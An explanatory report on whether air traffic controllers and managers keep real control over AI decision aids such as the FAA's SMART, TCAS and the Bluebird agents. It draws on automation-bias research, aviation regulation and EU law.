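Sources differ on how far ahead the FAA's SMART system works. Ryan (2026), in the AVweb news article *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, says hours or days. Daleo (2026), in *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*, says the program is intended to find problems weeks ahead but is starting with same-day delays.

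*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which oversees traffic flow nationwide. The Command Center passes the recommendations to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to carry them out. Controllers at those facilities then handle the resulting traffic.

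In an invented example, SMART predicts at noon that storms will cut arrivals at Dulles to 30 an hour from five o'clock, when 40 are due. The specialists recommend holding six flights on the ground and sending four others around the storms to the south. The Command Center considers the effect on the rest of the country and forwards the plan, and the managers at the centre accept it. At five, a controller in the southern sector has four extra aircraft. The controller can still turn, climb or slow any of them, and must do so if two come into conflict. But nobody asked this controller whether the four flights should come that way, and it is now too late to choose another plan.

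Unlike a proposed turn, the recommendation changes the traffic the controller has to deal with but not the controller's choice of manoeuvre. A test of SMART's effect should therefore compare traffic managers' plans with and without it. Comparing controllers' manoeuvres would miss most of the effect.

### Who really reviews a recommendation?

The FAA says its staff review every recommendation. Whether that review is a check on the machine depends on what the platform gives the specialists. The U.S. Department of Transportation's launch announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, describes specialists using the platform to see future conditions and then making recommendations themselves. But according to its subtitle, the platform combines data "to produce recommendations".

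If the specialists write the recommendations, SMART analyses the situation and people choose what to do about it, but nobody outside the specialists' team reviews a recommendation until it reaches Warrenton. If SMART writes them, it also proposes what to do, and the specialists are the first people who could refuse. It is unclear from public descriptions which is closer to daily practice.

The Command Center monitors traffic across the whole country, so it should notice a plan that moves congestion from Washington to Atlanta. It will also get a companion system called FMDS, which managers there will use to adjust schedules and flight paths. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, both systems analyse airline schedules and other data. If a schedule is wrong, both could produce the same wrong result.

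Local managers have the clearest power to refuse a recommendation, since the FAA states that they can accept or decline it. They may also know things that the data leave out, such as that a sector has been difficult all morning. But it is hard to tell how much they use their power to decline. Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* looked at the public material in October and found no criteria for accepting or declining a recommendation, and no account of what training local managers had completed on SMART or how they had been tested.

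Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily make a process safer. If three people each independently catch half of the bad recommendations, one in eight gets through, but if the second and third assume that the first has already checked, half get through. Skitka's experiment with two-person crews gives reason to worry about this, because the second person made no detectable difference. Plenty of time doesn't guarantee a good review either, as Layton's pilots showed with the route between the storms.

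Managers at the local facility are probably best placed to review a recommendation properly, provided they see the forecast behind it and at least one alternative. A manager who sees only "reroute these four flights" can judge whether the sector has room for them, but not whether the storms justify the detour.

Managers would also feel pressure to accept a detour, even if nobody told them to. If they refuse and the congestion arrives, the delay is easy to blame on the refusal, but few people notice if they accept a detour that turns out to be unnecessary and the flights land a little late.

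### The FAA's figures and the lawmakers' questions

On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en-route centers. In the first results, which Ryan reports, the FAA said SMART had helped change the routes of 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

The 180 flights over 50 days average fewer than four a day, at three airports that together handle well over a thousand takeoffs and landings daily. The FAA may have been careful, or SMART may seldom have found anything worth changing. The FAA's figures also omit how many recommendations the specialists sent and how many the local managers declined. If the 10-minute saving is measured against the original flight plan, some of it may have come from traffic managers who would have changed the route anyway, as they have done for decades.

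The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, told Daleo that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of SMART. Major airlines had been involved and largely supported it, but had some worries. Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), a second-hand summary of a Politico report, reports that days before the launch, airlines still could not find out whether they could opt out.

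Leaving out the union matters for practical reasons as well as for industrial relations, because controllers in the receiving sectors are the people most likely to know when a reroute that looks sensible on a national map causes trouble locally.

On 9 October, 25 members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART. In their letter, which the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, they say that frontline staff learned of the launch a few days in advance or not at all. They request the safety evaluation and ask how accurate the models are in severe weather or with degraded data, and what measures the FAA would use to judge a planned 90-day trial. They also refer to legal requirements for testing and oversight.

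The lawmakers asked what weight controllers and traffic management specialists should give SMART's recommendations, and whether they can override one after local leaders have accepted it. They also asked how the FAA records and evaluates acceptances and overrides. A controller must be able to depart from a plan to keep aircraft apart, because controllers are still responsible for doing so. It is less clear whether a controller may depart from a plan just because it seems poor.

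The FAA's replies have been general. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported that a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of Representative Don Beyer's concerns. Beyer still signed the letter a week later. In an email reported on 13 October, the agency said it was still testing SMART, training employees and assessing the program, and described the route a recommendation takes. The November announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. It came 50 days after the launch, although the lawmakers had understood that the 90-day evaluation would finish before SMART went nationwide.

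A second letter, from 24 House Democrats, followed on 24 November. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) quotes their complaint that they had yet to receive "any substantive information" proving proper validation. They asked for an answer by 30 November and raised reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout. If the reports are true, local managers may find it harder to decline individual recommendations, though the reports concern only the rollout itself.

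According to the FAA, SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This gives SMART at least one protection that doesn't depend on anybody's judgement, since a faulty recommendation can reach an aircraft only if people pass it on. The FAA said this after a telecommunications failure stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours on 13 November, three days after the expansion. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency ruled SMART out as a cause and that officials traced the trouble to ageing equipment.

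### TCAS, an "advisory" that pilots must follow

A TCAS instruction is called a resolution advisory, but the pilot must follow it unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This applies even if the controller has just given the opposite instruction.

The reason is that TCAS usually instructs two crews at once. The units in the two aircraft exchange signals so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. At the standard rate of 1,500 feet a minute, each aircraft moves 750 feet in 30 seconds, which adds 1,500 feet of vertical separation if both comply and none if both climb. There is also no time to discuss the instruction, because the calculation assumes that the pilot reacts within about five seconds.

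Pilots did not always treat TCAS advisories as binding. The National Research Council reported in 1998 that pilots ignored or incorrectly followed 30 to 50 percent of them. The pilot was obeying a controller in only a minority of the ignored cases. False alarms had made pilots distrust the system. In one simulation, pilots also disregarded advisories because they judged safety by distance, whereas TCAS calculates the time left before a collision, which can be short even when two aircraft are miles apart.

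Those who did comply often changed altitude by about 600 feet when the manual recommended 300. Some moved more than 1,000 feet, into levels where other aircraft might be flying. They also didn't always tell the controller. The report warned that if only one of the two aircraft followed the advice, "a bad situation could become worse".

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working two positions alone. Maintenance work had disabled his radar's visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't reach him.

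The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed its instruction. The Tupolev's crew had already begun descending, and they continued when the controller repeated his instruction. Both aircraft were descending when they collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

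The two instructions were dangerous in combination, but either could have worked alone. The Tupolev had lost about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed below the 757 if the 757 had stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have passed above the 757.

The controller could not have known that he was contradicting a TCAS advisory, because the advisories did not appear on his screen. The 757's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but he was busy with another flight and didn't hear them. Four years before the collision, the National Research Council had recommended sending advisories to controllers' displays.

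The rules of the time were unclear about whether a TCAS advisory or a controller's instruction took priority. Two Japanese airliners had narrowly missed each other in a similar way in January 2001. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization stated explicitly that TCAS takes priority. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not give that aircraft instructions that would change its path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict.

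TCAS shows that reducing a system's influence over the person deciding is not always better. A controller who refuses a turn proposed several minutes ahead can choose another solution, but a pilot who refuses a TCAS advisory also undermines the solution for the other crew, who can't know about the refusal. The same problem would arise if a ground system sent its own resolution to an aircraft in the last two minutes, as one design described earlier would, while the controller was giving a different one by radio. Such a system would need a rule about which instruction takes priority and a way to show the controller what it had sent.

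### ARGOS and Project Bluebird

Systems that choose manoeuvres for controllers are still on trial. Carvell and colleagues say that ARGOS, a Eurocontrol prototype, has come closest to automating these decisions. It was not in operation when they wrote, and it finds solutions with hand-written rules of thumb instead of recent AI methods. There appear to be no public figures on how often controllers accept its solutions. Before ARGOS enters service, it is important to know whether a controller must approve each instruction or can only stop it, because if the controller does nothing, the instruction is issued only under the second arrangement.

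Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has published results for agents that control simulated traffic by themselves. One agent, Hawk, follows a decision tree its developers built from interviews with experts. Another, Falcon, searches for the most efficient safe set of routes. Carvell and colleagues tested both agents on a version of the examination that new trainees take at the end of NATS's basic course, after about five months.

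Each agent handled three half-hour exercises that its developers had not been able to practise on. Instructors watched and wrote reports, and a certified assessor gave the final grades:

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
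| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

A trainee has to be satisfactory in everything, so neither agent passed. The assessment left out radio communication and human factors, which real trainees also have to pass. Hawk improved quickly, though, in response to specific criticism. In January some of its aircraft left the sector at the wrong level, one of them badly enough to involve two other sectors. In August every aircraft reached its agreed level. These results are more than a year old, and both agents were still in development.

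The grades depend on judgement, so the researchers checked whether instructors agreed. At least seven instructors scored each of 19 runs, some performed by agents and others by human trainees. Their scores correlated moderately (0.59 on average), and the instructors were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees.

The assessors recorded no loss of separation by either agent, but both fell short of the fail-safe standard that the course teaches. According to one set of comments, Hawk gave one unsafe instruction and failed six times to ensure that aircraft would stay apart without further instructions.

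A busy controller might not notice that a system's plan had no margin for a late reply, because the proposed turn would look competent and the display would show a predicted distance of more than 5 miles. The fault could be even harder to notice in a system with good grades for planning and controlling, because controllers have less reason to check proposals that are usually sound.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a newer Bluebird agent that tries to address the problem by simulating a plan before committing to it. Mallard starts with the most efficient route for each aircraft and simulates up to an hour of traffic. It then repeats the simulation with different winds, slow pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. If two aircraft come too close, it tries a standard solution from a list drawn up with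 experts, such as moving both to parallel lanes, and repeats the simulations to check that the change hasn't caused a new conflict.

To keep the search manageable, Mallard works only in airspace with fixed routes and lanes. In open airspace, one aircraft has 72 possible headings in steps of 5 degrees and about 20 levels, or 1,440 combinations, and two aircraft have about two million. Lanes reduce these to a short list, but they also prevent Mallard from suggesting a slight turn that a controller might have preferred.

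So far, Kent and colleagues have only tested Mallard in simplified scenarios and collected preliminary reviews from British controllers. The reviews suggest that Mallard reasons in ways controllers recognise. Mallard also records which conflict prompted each instruction, so a person can look up the reason.

It is less clear when that person would check the instructions. Kent and colleagues say that Mallard issues instructions itself, but also that it proposes instructions that operators can examine. Mallard updates its plan every few seconds, so a proposal might change while a controller spent ten seconds checking it. A version for controllers would have to keep each proposal unchanged for long enough to check, and warn them if it became unsafe in the meantime.

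The Bluebird tests can't show how controllers would respond to such proposals, because the agents worked alone. Instructors find Hawk's methods more recognisable than Falcon's, which tend to favour efficient paths over orderly habits. The experiments on strategic conformance suggest that controllers might accept Hawk's proposals more readily, whether or not they were safer.

### How often do people refuse?

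TCAS is the only system in this section with a published refusal rate, and that rate, 30 to 50 percent in the 1990s, is for pilots under older rules. There appear to be no public field data on how often people accept, change or decline proposals from arrival managers, ARGOS or SMART.

SMART would be the easiest place to start because its recommendations already pass through only a few offices. The FAA could publish how many recommendations the specialists sent, how many each facility declined, and why. It should also count separately the recommendations that facilities accepted, those they changed, and those that expired without an answer.

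These counts would show whether anyone ever rejects SMART's advice, but not whether SMART had changed the plan. To find that out, the specialists could write down their own plans before opening SMART's forecast on randomly selected days. The difference between those plans and the ones they finally sent would be the first field measurement of conditioning in the system.

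## Does the right to refuse keep the controller in charge?

The rules give controllers formal authority to refuse a proposed turn, and FAA facilities formal authority to decline a recommendation from SMART. Effective control also requires the ability to recognise a bad proposal and replace it with a better one in time. The controller in the Überlingen collision had full authority over both aircraft, but he was working two positions alone without some of his equipment.

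Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out what human oversight of an AI system needs to work. Overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to step in, and there must still be something useful they can do. The researchers applied the framework to four fields, including air traffic control, but didn't measure whether it makes oversight more effective.

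For a controller judging a proposal, the conditions come down to four things:

- time to check the proposal, with enough left over to carry out another solution
- information that does not come from the system that made the proposal
- the competence to judge the proposal and to solve the conflict without it
- freedom to refuse without a penalty

A controller who lacks any one of these may be unable to use the others. For example, plenty of time doesn't help a controller who can see only the system's own forecast.

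### Thirty seconds to judge a turn

Suppose a system proposes a right turn for a 737 and will send the instruction in 30 seconds unless the controller refuses. Thirty seconds is plenty of time to press a button, and the controllers in MUFASA needed only a few seconds on average.

Working out an alternative takes longer than checking a suggested turn. In NASA's 2015 simulation, controllers gave an instruction that quickly in only about half of the conflicts the system had found for them. So a controller may have time to check the turn but not to work out a different one.

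How much a late refusal matters depends on how close the conflict is. By the geometry behind the solution space diagram, the 737 needs a right turn of at least 11 degrees five minutes before the two jets would meet and at least 12 degrees half a minute later, so a controller who waits that long to refuse has lost very little. Two minutes before they would meet, the 737 needs at least 28 degrees, and half a minute later it needs 37, so refusing a slightly clumsy turn at that point could be worse than accepting it.

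Controllers have independent information about some faults. For example, they can see on the radar display that a suggested turn points the 737 at another aircraft. But if the turn is based on a wrong wind forecast, the display may show nothing that contradicts it, as with the storm forecast in Layton's experiment.

A licensed controller should be competent to judge a single turn the system proposes. Solving a conflict between aircraft without the system is a separate skill, and it could fade in someone who has mostly approved proposals for years.

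A controller's freedom to refuse depends partly on how much effort refusing takes. Here the controller can accept a suggestion by doing nothing, but refusing means pressing a button, finding another solution and giving the instruction. A busy controller therefore has a reason to let the countdown run out, even with no threat of discipline.

Gaube and colleagues list responses besides accepting or overriding a recommendation. A controller can modify it, check with a pilot or supervisor, switch off the function or report a fault to technical support. Checking with someone else could easily use up the 30 seconds.

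They also write that infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of" in air traffic control. They seem to mean major failures in which a centre falls back on basic backup equipment. But oversight is also infeasible when a proposal takes effect before a busy controller has looked at it, and this can happen when all the equipment is working.

### Supervising a system that is nearly always right

The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues argued in 2019 that human supervision weakens as a system becomes reliable but not perfect. They built on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that if a computer makes decisions because it is better at them than people are, a person can't check each one in real time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

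Zerilli and colleagues describe four difficulties in supervising an automated system. The system may be too fast or too complicated for people to follow. People struggle to keep watching something that rarely goes wrong, they start to assume that it is right, and they lose the skills they would need to take over. Zerilli and colleagues concentrate on the assumption that the system is right, which they think affects experts as much as novices and changes little with training.

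On this view, fairly good systems are the most dangerous, because they work well enough that people stop checking them but still fail often enough to need checking. People keep checking a poor system because it keeps failing, and a nearly perfect one hardly needs checking.

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that in high-stakes work, people should hand a decision over to a system only if it is significantly better at it than a proficient human expert. People should then leave that decision to the system and concentrate on the rest of the job. Even if no system is good enough for the whole job, one may be good enough for a small part of it.

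New Zealand's accident insurer planned a claims system that could accept simple claims but not decline any, so its mistakes might cost money but could not deny anyone cover. In air traffic control, a similar division might let a system transfer flights to the next sector's frequency while controllers still handle conflicts between aircraft.

The psychology in this argument fits much of the evidence on automation bias and complacency. But weaker supervision doesn't always mean worse results. Suppose that a share *f* of a system's proposals are bad. The controller catches and corrects a share *c* of the bad ones, but also replaces a share *s* of the good ones with something bad. Review by the controller reduces the number of bad outcomes if

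*fc* > (1 − *f*)*s*

If the controller catches half of the bad proposals and spoils one in 1,000 good ones, review helps as long as more than about one proposal in 500 is bad. If complacency cuts the share caught to 10%, review helps only when more than about one in 100 is bad. When controllers are complacent, a system can therefore be less reliable and still do better without review.

These figures are invented, and the formula treats all bad outcomes as equally serious. An average error rate can also hide poor performance in the cases that matter most. A system that makes fewer errors than controllers on ordinary days but more around thunderstorms should not operate unsupervised in a storm.

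For resolving conflicts en route, the published tests don't yet support handing over, since neither Bluebird agent passed on safety.

Zerilli and colleagues also suggest that people can sometimes work safely with a clearly inferior tool because they won't rely on it too much. A poor tool may prevent complacency but still do harm in other ways, as an aid with constant false alarms did in one study that Rein and colleagues reviewed.

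### A decision-maker or someone to blame?

There are good reasons to keep a person making the decision. Controllers may know things that the software doesn't, for example that a pilot sounded unsure about the last instruction. Controllers and software also make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. The FAA's controllers did this when they turned down levels meant for traffic going the other way. Somebody also has to be able to take over when the equipment fails. After an incident, investigators can ask a controller what they saw and why they made their decision.

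Most of these benefits depend on the four conditions. If the controller has no time or no independent information, keeping them as the official decision-maker does little for safety but still affects who gets the blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent, and that individual overseers can become scapegoats for designers and organisations. They cite the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because the operator protects the system by taking the blame, much as the front of a car protects the passengers by crumpling.

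On a single shift, the same controller can make the decision about the 737 when there are five minutes left and traffic is light, but be largely left with the system's suggestion when there are two minutes left, a pilot is calling and a countdown is running.

Blame can fall on people other than the last person involved. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) argues that designers, manufacturers or regulators can be to blame for harm caused by an autonomous machine, and that the real problem is a lack of control over the machine's risks. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide. The case doesn't show how the court would have treated the controller, because a man who lost his family in the collision had killed him in 2004.

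Gaube and colleagues would divide oversight among more people. Controllers would deal with individual proposals, engineers would look for patterns over weeks or months, and compliance staff would check that the organisation follows the rules. A controller who sees one odd turn may think nothing of it, but an engineer might find the same odd turn in ten sectors. The danger is that everyone relies on somebody else. The researchers found this risk when they applied their framework to hiring, even with only two official overseers.

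### Do logged refusals push controllers to accept?

Air traffic control systems log every action controllers take. Gaube and colleagues expect developers to study which recommendations controllers accept and reject in order to find faults in the software. But if managers use the same records to judge individuals, refusals may look worse than acceptances.

The managers who review SMART's recommendations face a similar imbalance. If two aircraft come too close after a refusal, the log shows that a person overruled the system, but a controller who accepted a faulty proposal can blame the system.

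Suppose a controller thinks the proposed turn has 4 chances in 10,000 of causing a loss of separation, and their own solution has 2. They also expect five times as much blame for a loss of separation if they overruled the system as if they followed it. Over 10,000 such decisions, the expected blame is 4 × 1 = 4 units for accepting and 2 × 5 = 10 units for refusing. A controller who mainly wants to avoid blame will accept the turn, even though they believe it is twice as risky.

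Some controllers may plausibly reason this way, but there seems to be no direct evidence that liability or logging makes them accept more suggestions. Controllers in the MUFASA experiment refused many safe proposals, but they faced no consequences for refusing. Controllers might refuse less often in a real control room, though the experiment can't be used to estimate how much less.

Accountability can also make people more careful. In an experiment published by Skitka and colleagues in 2000, people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The results were not conclusive, according to a later review, but they suggest that it matters what people have to answer for. People have a reason to check a system's suggestion if they must justify every decision, but a reason to accept it if they must justify only refusals.

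The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI and found that accountability was among their main concerns. About two-thirds rejected at least one use. The survey measured their attitudes to AI in general, not how they would respond to a proposal on the screen.

European aviation law includes a principle called *just culture*, under which organisations should not punish front-line staff for honest mistakes that are reasonable given their training and experience. The principle doesn't cover gross negligence. It should protect a controller who refuses a system's suggestion in good faith, but it doesn't remove smaller burdens such as having to explain each refusal to a supervisor.

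A centre could reduce the imbalance by reviewing a random sample of acceptances along with the refusals. It could also test whether the imbalance matters by running a simulation in which one group of controllers has to explain their refusals, a second has to explain a sample of all their decisions, and a third explains nothing. If the first group accepted more faulty proposals than either of the others, the one-sided review would be the likely cause.

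### What aviation regulators ask for

EASA (2026) divides AI in aviation into four broad levels. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not EASA's own:

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Cleaning up radar data |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decision | A turn that the controller has to approve |
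| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A turn that goes out unless the controller refuses |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A system that separates the traffic alone |

Like the older ten-level scale, these levels describe who acts, which only partly determines how much a system influences the controller. For example, a display of safe headings and a single proposed turn could both be Level 1.

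EASA recognises in its paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop'" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. They could usefully ask this about a 30-second limit.

The paper also says that AI tools used by aviation organisations may not need formal approval if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. A developer might use the same reasoning to count the controller's approval of a proposal as verification, but it should count only if there is evidence that controllers catch faulty proposals under realistic workload.

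None of this yet amounts to binding AI rules for controllers' tools. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes as the first part of a two-stage proposal. In its September 2026 paper, EASA still calls them a proposal and doesn't mention a second part. In June 2026 the agency also published draft guidance on Level 3, where it says the human user may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation".

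The FAA has taken a more general approach. In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety, it favours using existing safety procedures and introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It also advises against treating AI as a person, which keeps responsibility with the people and organisations that build and use it. The roadmap is a plan and doesn't set binding conditions for a controller's right to refuse. With SMART, the FAA relies on staff review and local facilities' right to decline.

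### How far does the EU's AI Act reach?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Knowing about the bias is unlikely to be enough. Skitka's students knew their aid could give wrong directions and still followed most of them. Zerilli and colleagues cite other studies in which explicit briefings about the risk did not reduce the bias. Giving controllers time and independent information would probably help more than warning them.

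Article 14 applies to controllers' tools only indirectly, through the EU's civil aviation regulation. When the European Commission writes detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are "safety components", it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. EASA drew up its 2025 proposal in response to those requirements.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation. The requirements need only be "taken into account", so the Commission can still adapt them, and controllers won't know what they are entitled to until the aviation rules are final. Even in industries where Article 14 applies directly, the July regulation postponed it to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

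The same regulation narrowed the definition of "safety component" to a component intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. The regulation's introduction excludes systems intended only for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or efficiency. A tool that resolves conflicts should clearly qualify. The developer of an arrival manager could argue that it only improves efficiency, and whether it qualifies would then depend on whether a faulty landing order could endanger aircraft.

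### When does a recommendation count as the decision?

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide when a recommendation counts as the decision itself. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that gives banks a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA produced the score, but a bank decided whether to grant the loan.

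The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court was also concerned that if the score didn't count as a decision, applicants could lose their right to meaningful information about how the agency had calculated it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, human involvement at the banks made no difference because the banks followed the scores almost every time.

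This approach looks at what people do with a recommendation, which is more informative than whose name is on the decision. But it tests how often people agree with the recommendation, not conditioning, which is how much the recommendation changes what they do. Suppose a bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores and would have refused 90% of them without a score. The bank follows the score in almost all cases, but the score has changed only 8% of the outcomes. If controllers accept a proposed turn 70% of the time and would never have chosen it themselves, acceptance is well short of "almost all cases", but conditioning is 70 percentage points.

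The difference is reasonable given the court's aim. A loan applicant needs an explanation of the score even if the bank would have refused anyway, while someone evaluating a conflict tool needs to know what the tool changed.

The ruling doesn't directly govern air traffic control, because the law behind it protects people from automated decisions about them. The court's order, which Michalsons quotes, concerns a contract with a person and a probability based on that person's data. A conflict tool works with the positions and speeds of aircraft, and a turn for the 737 doesn't determine any passenger's legal rights.

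The ruling could become relevant to the controllers themselves. If a centre used software to score each controller from its log of refusals, and managers almost always followed the scores when deciding on promotions or dismissals, the situation would be much closer to SCHUFA's.
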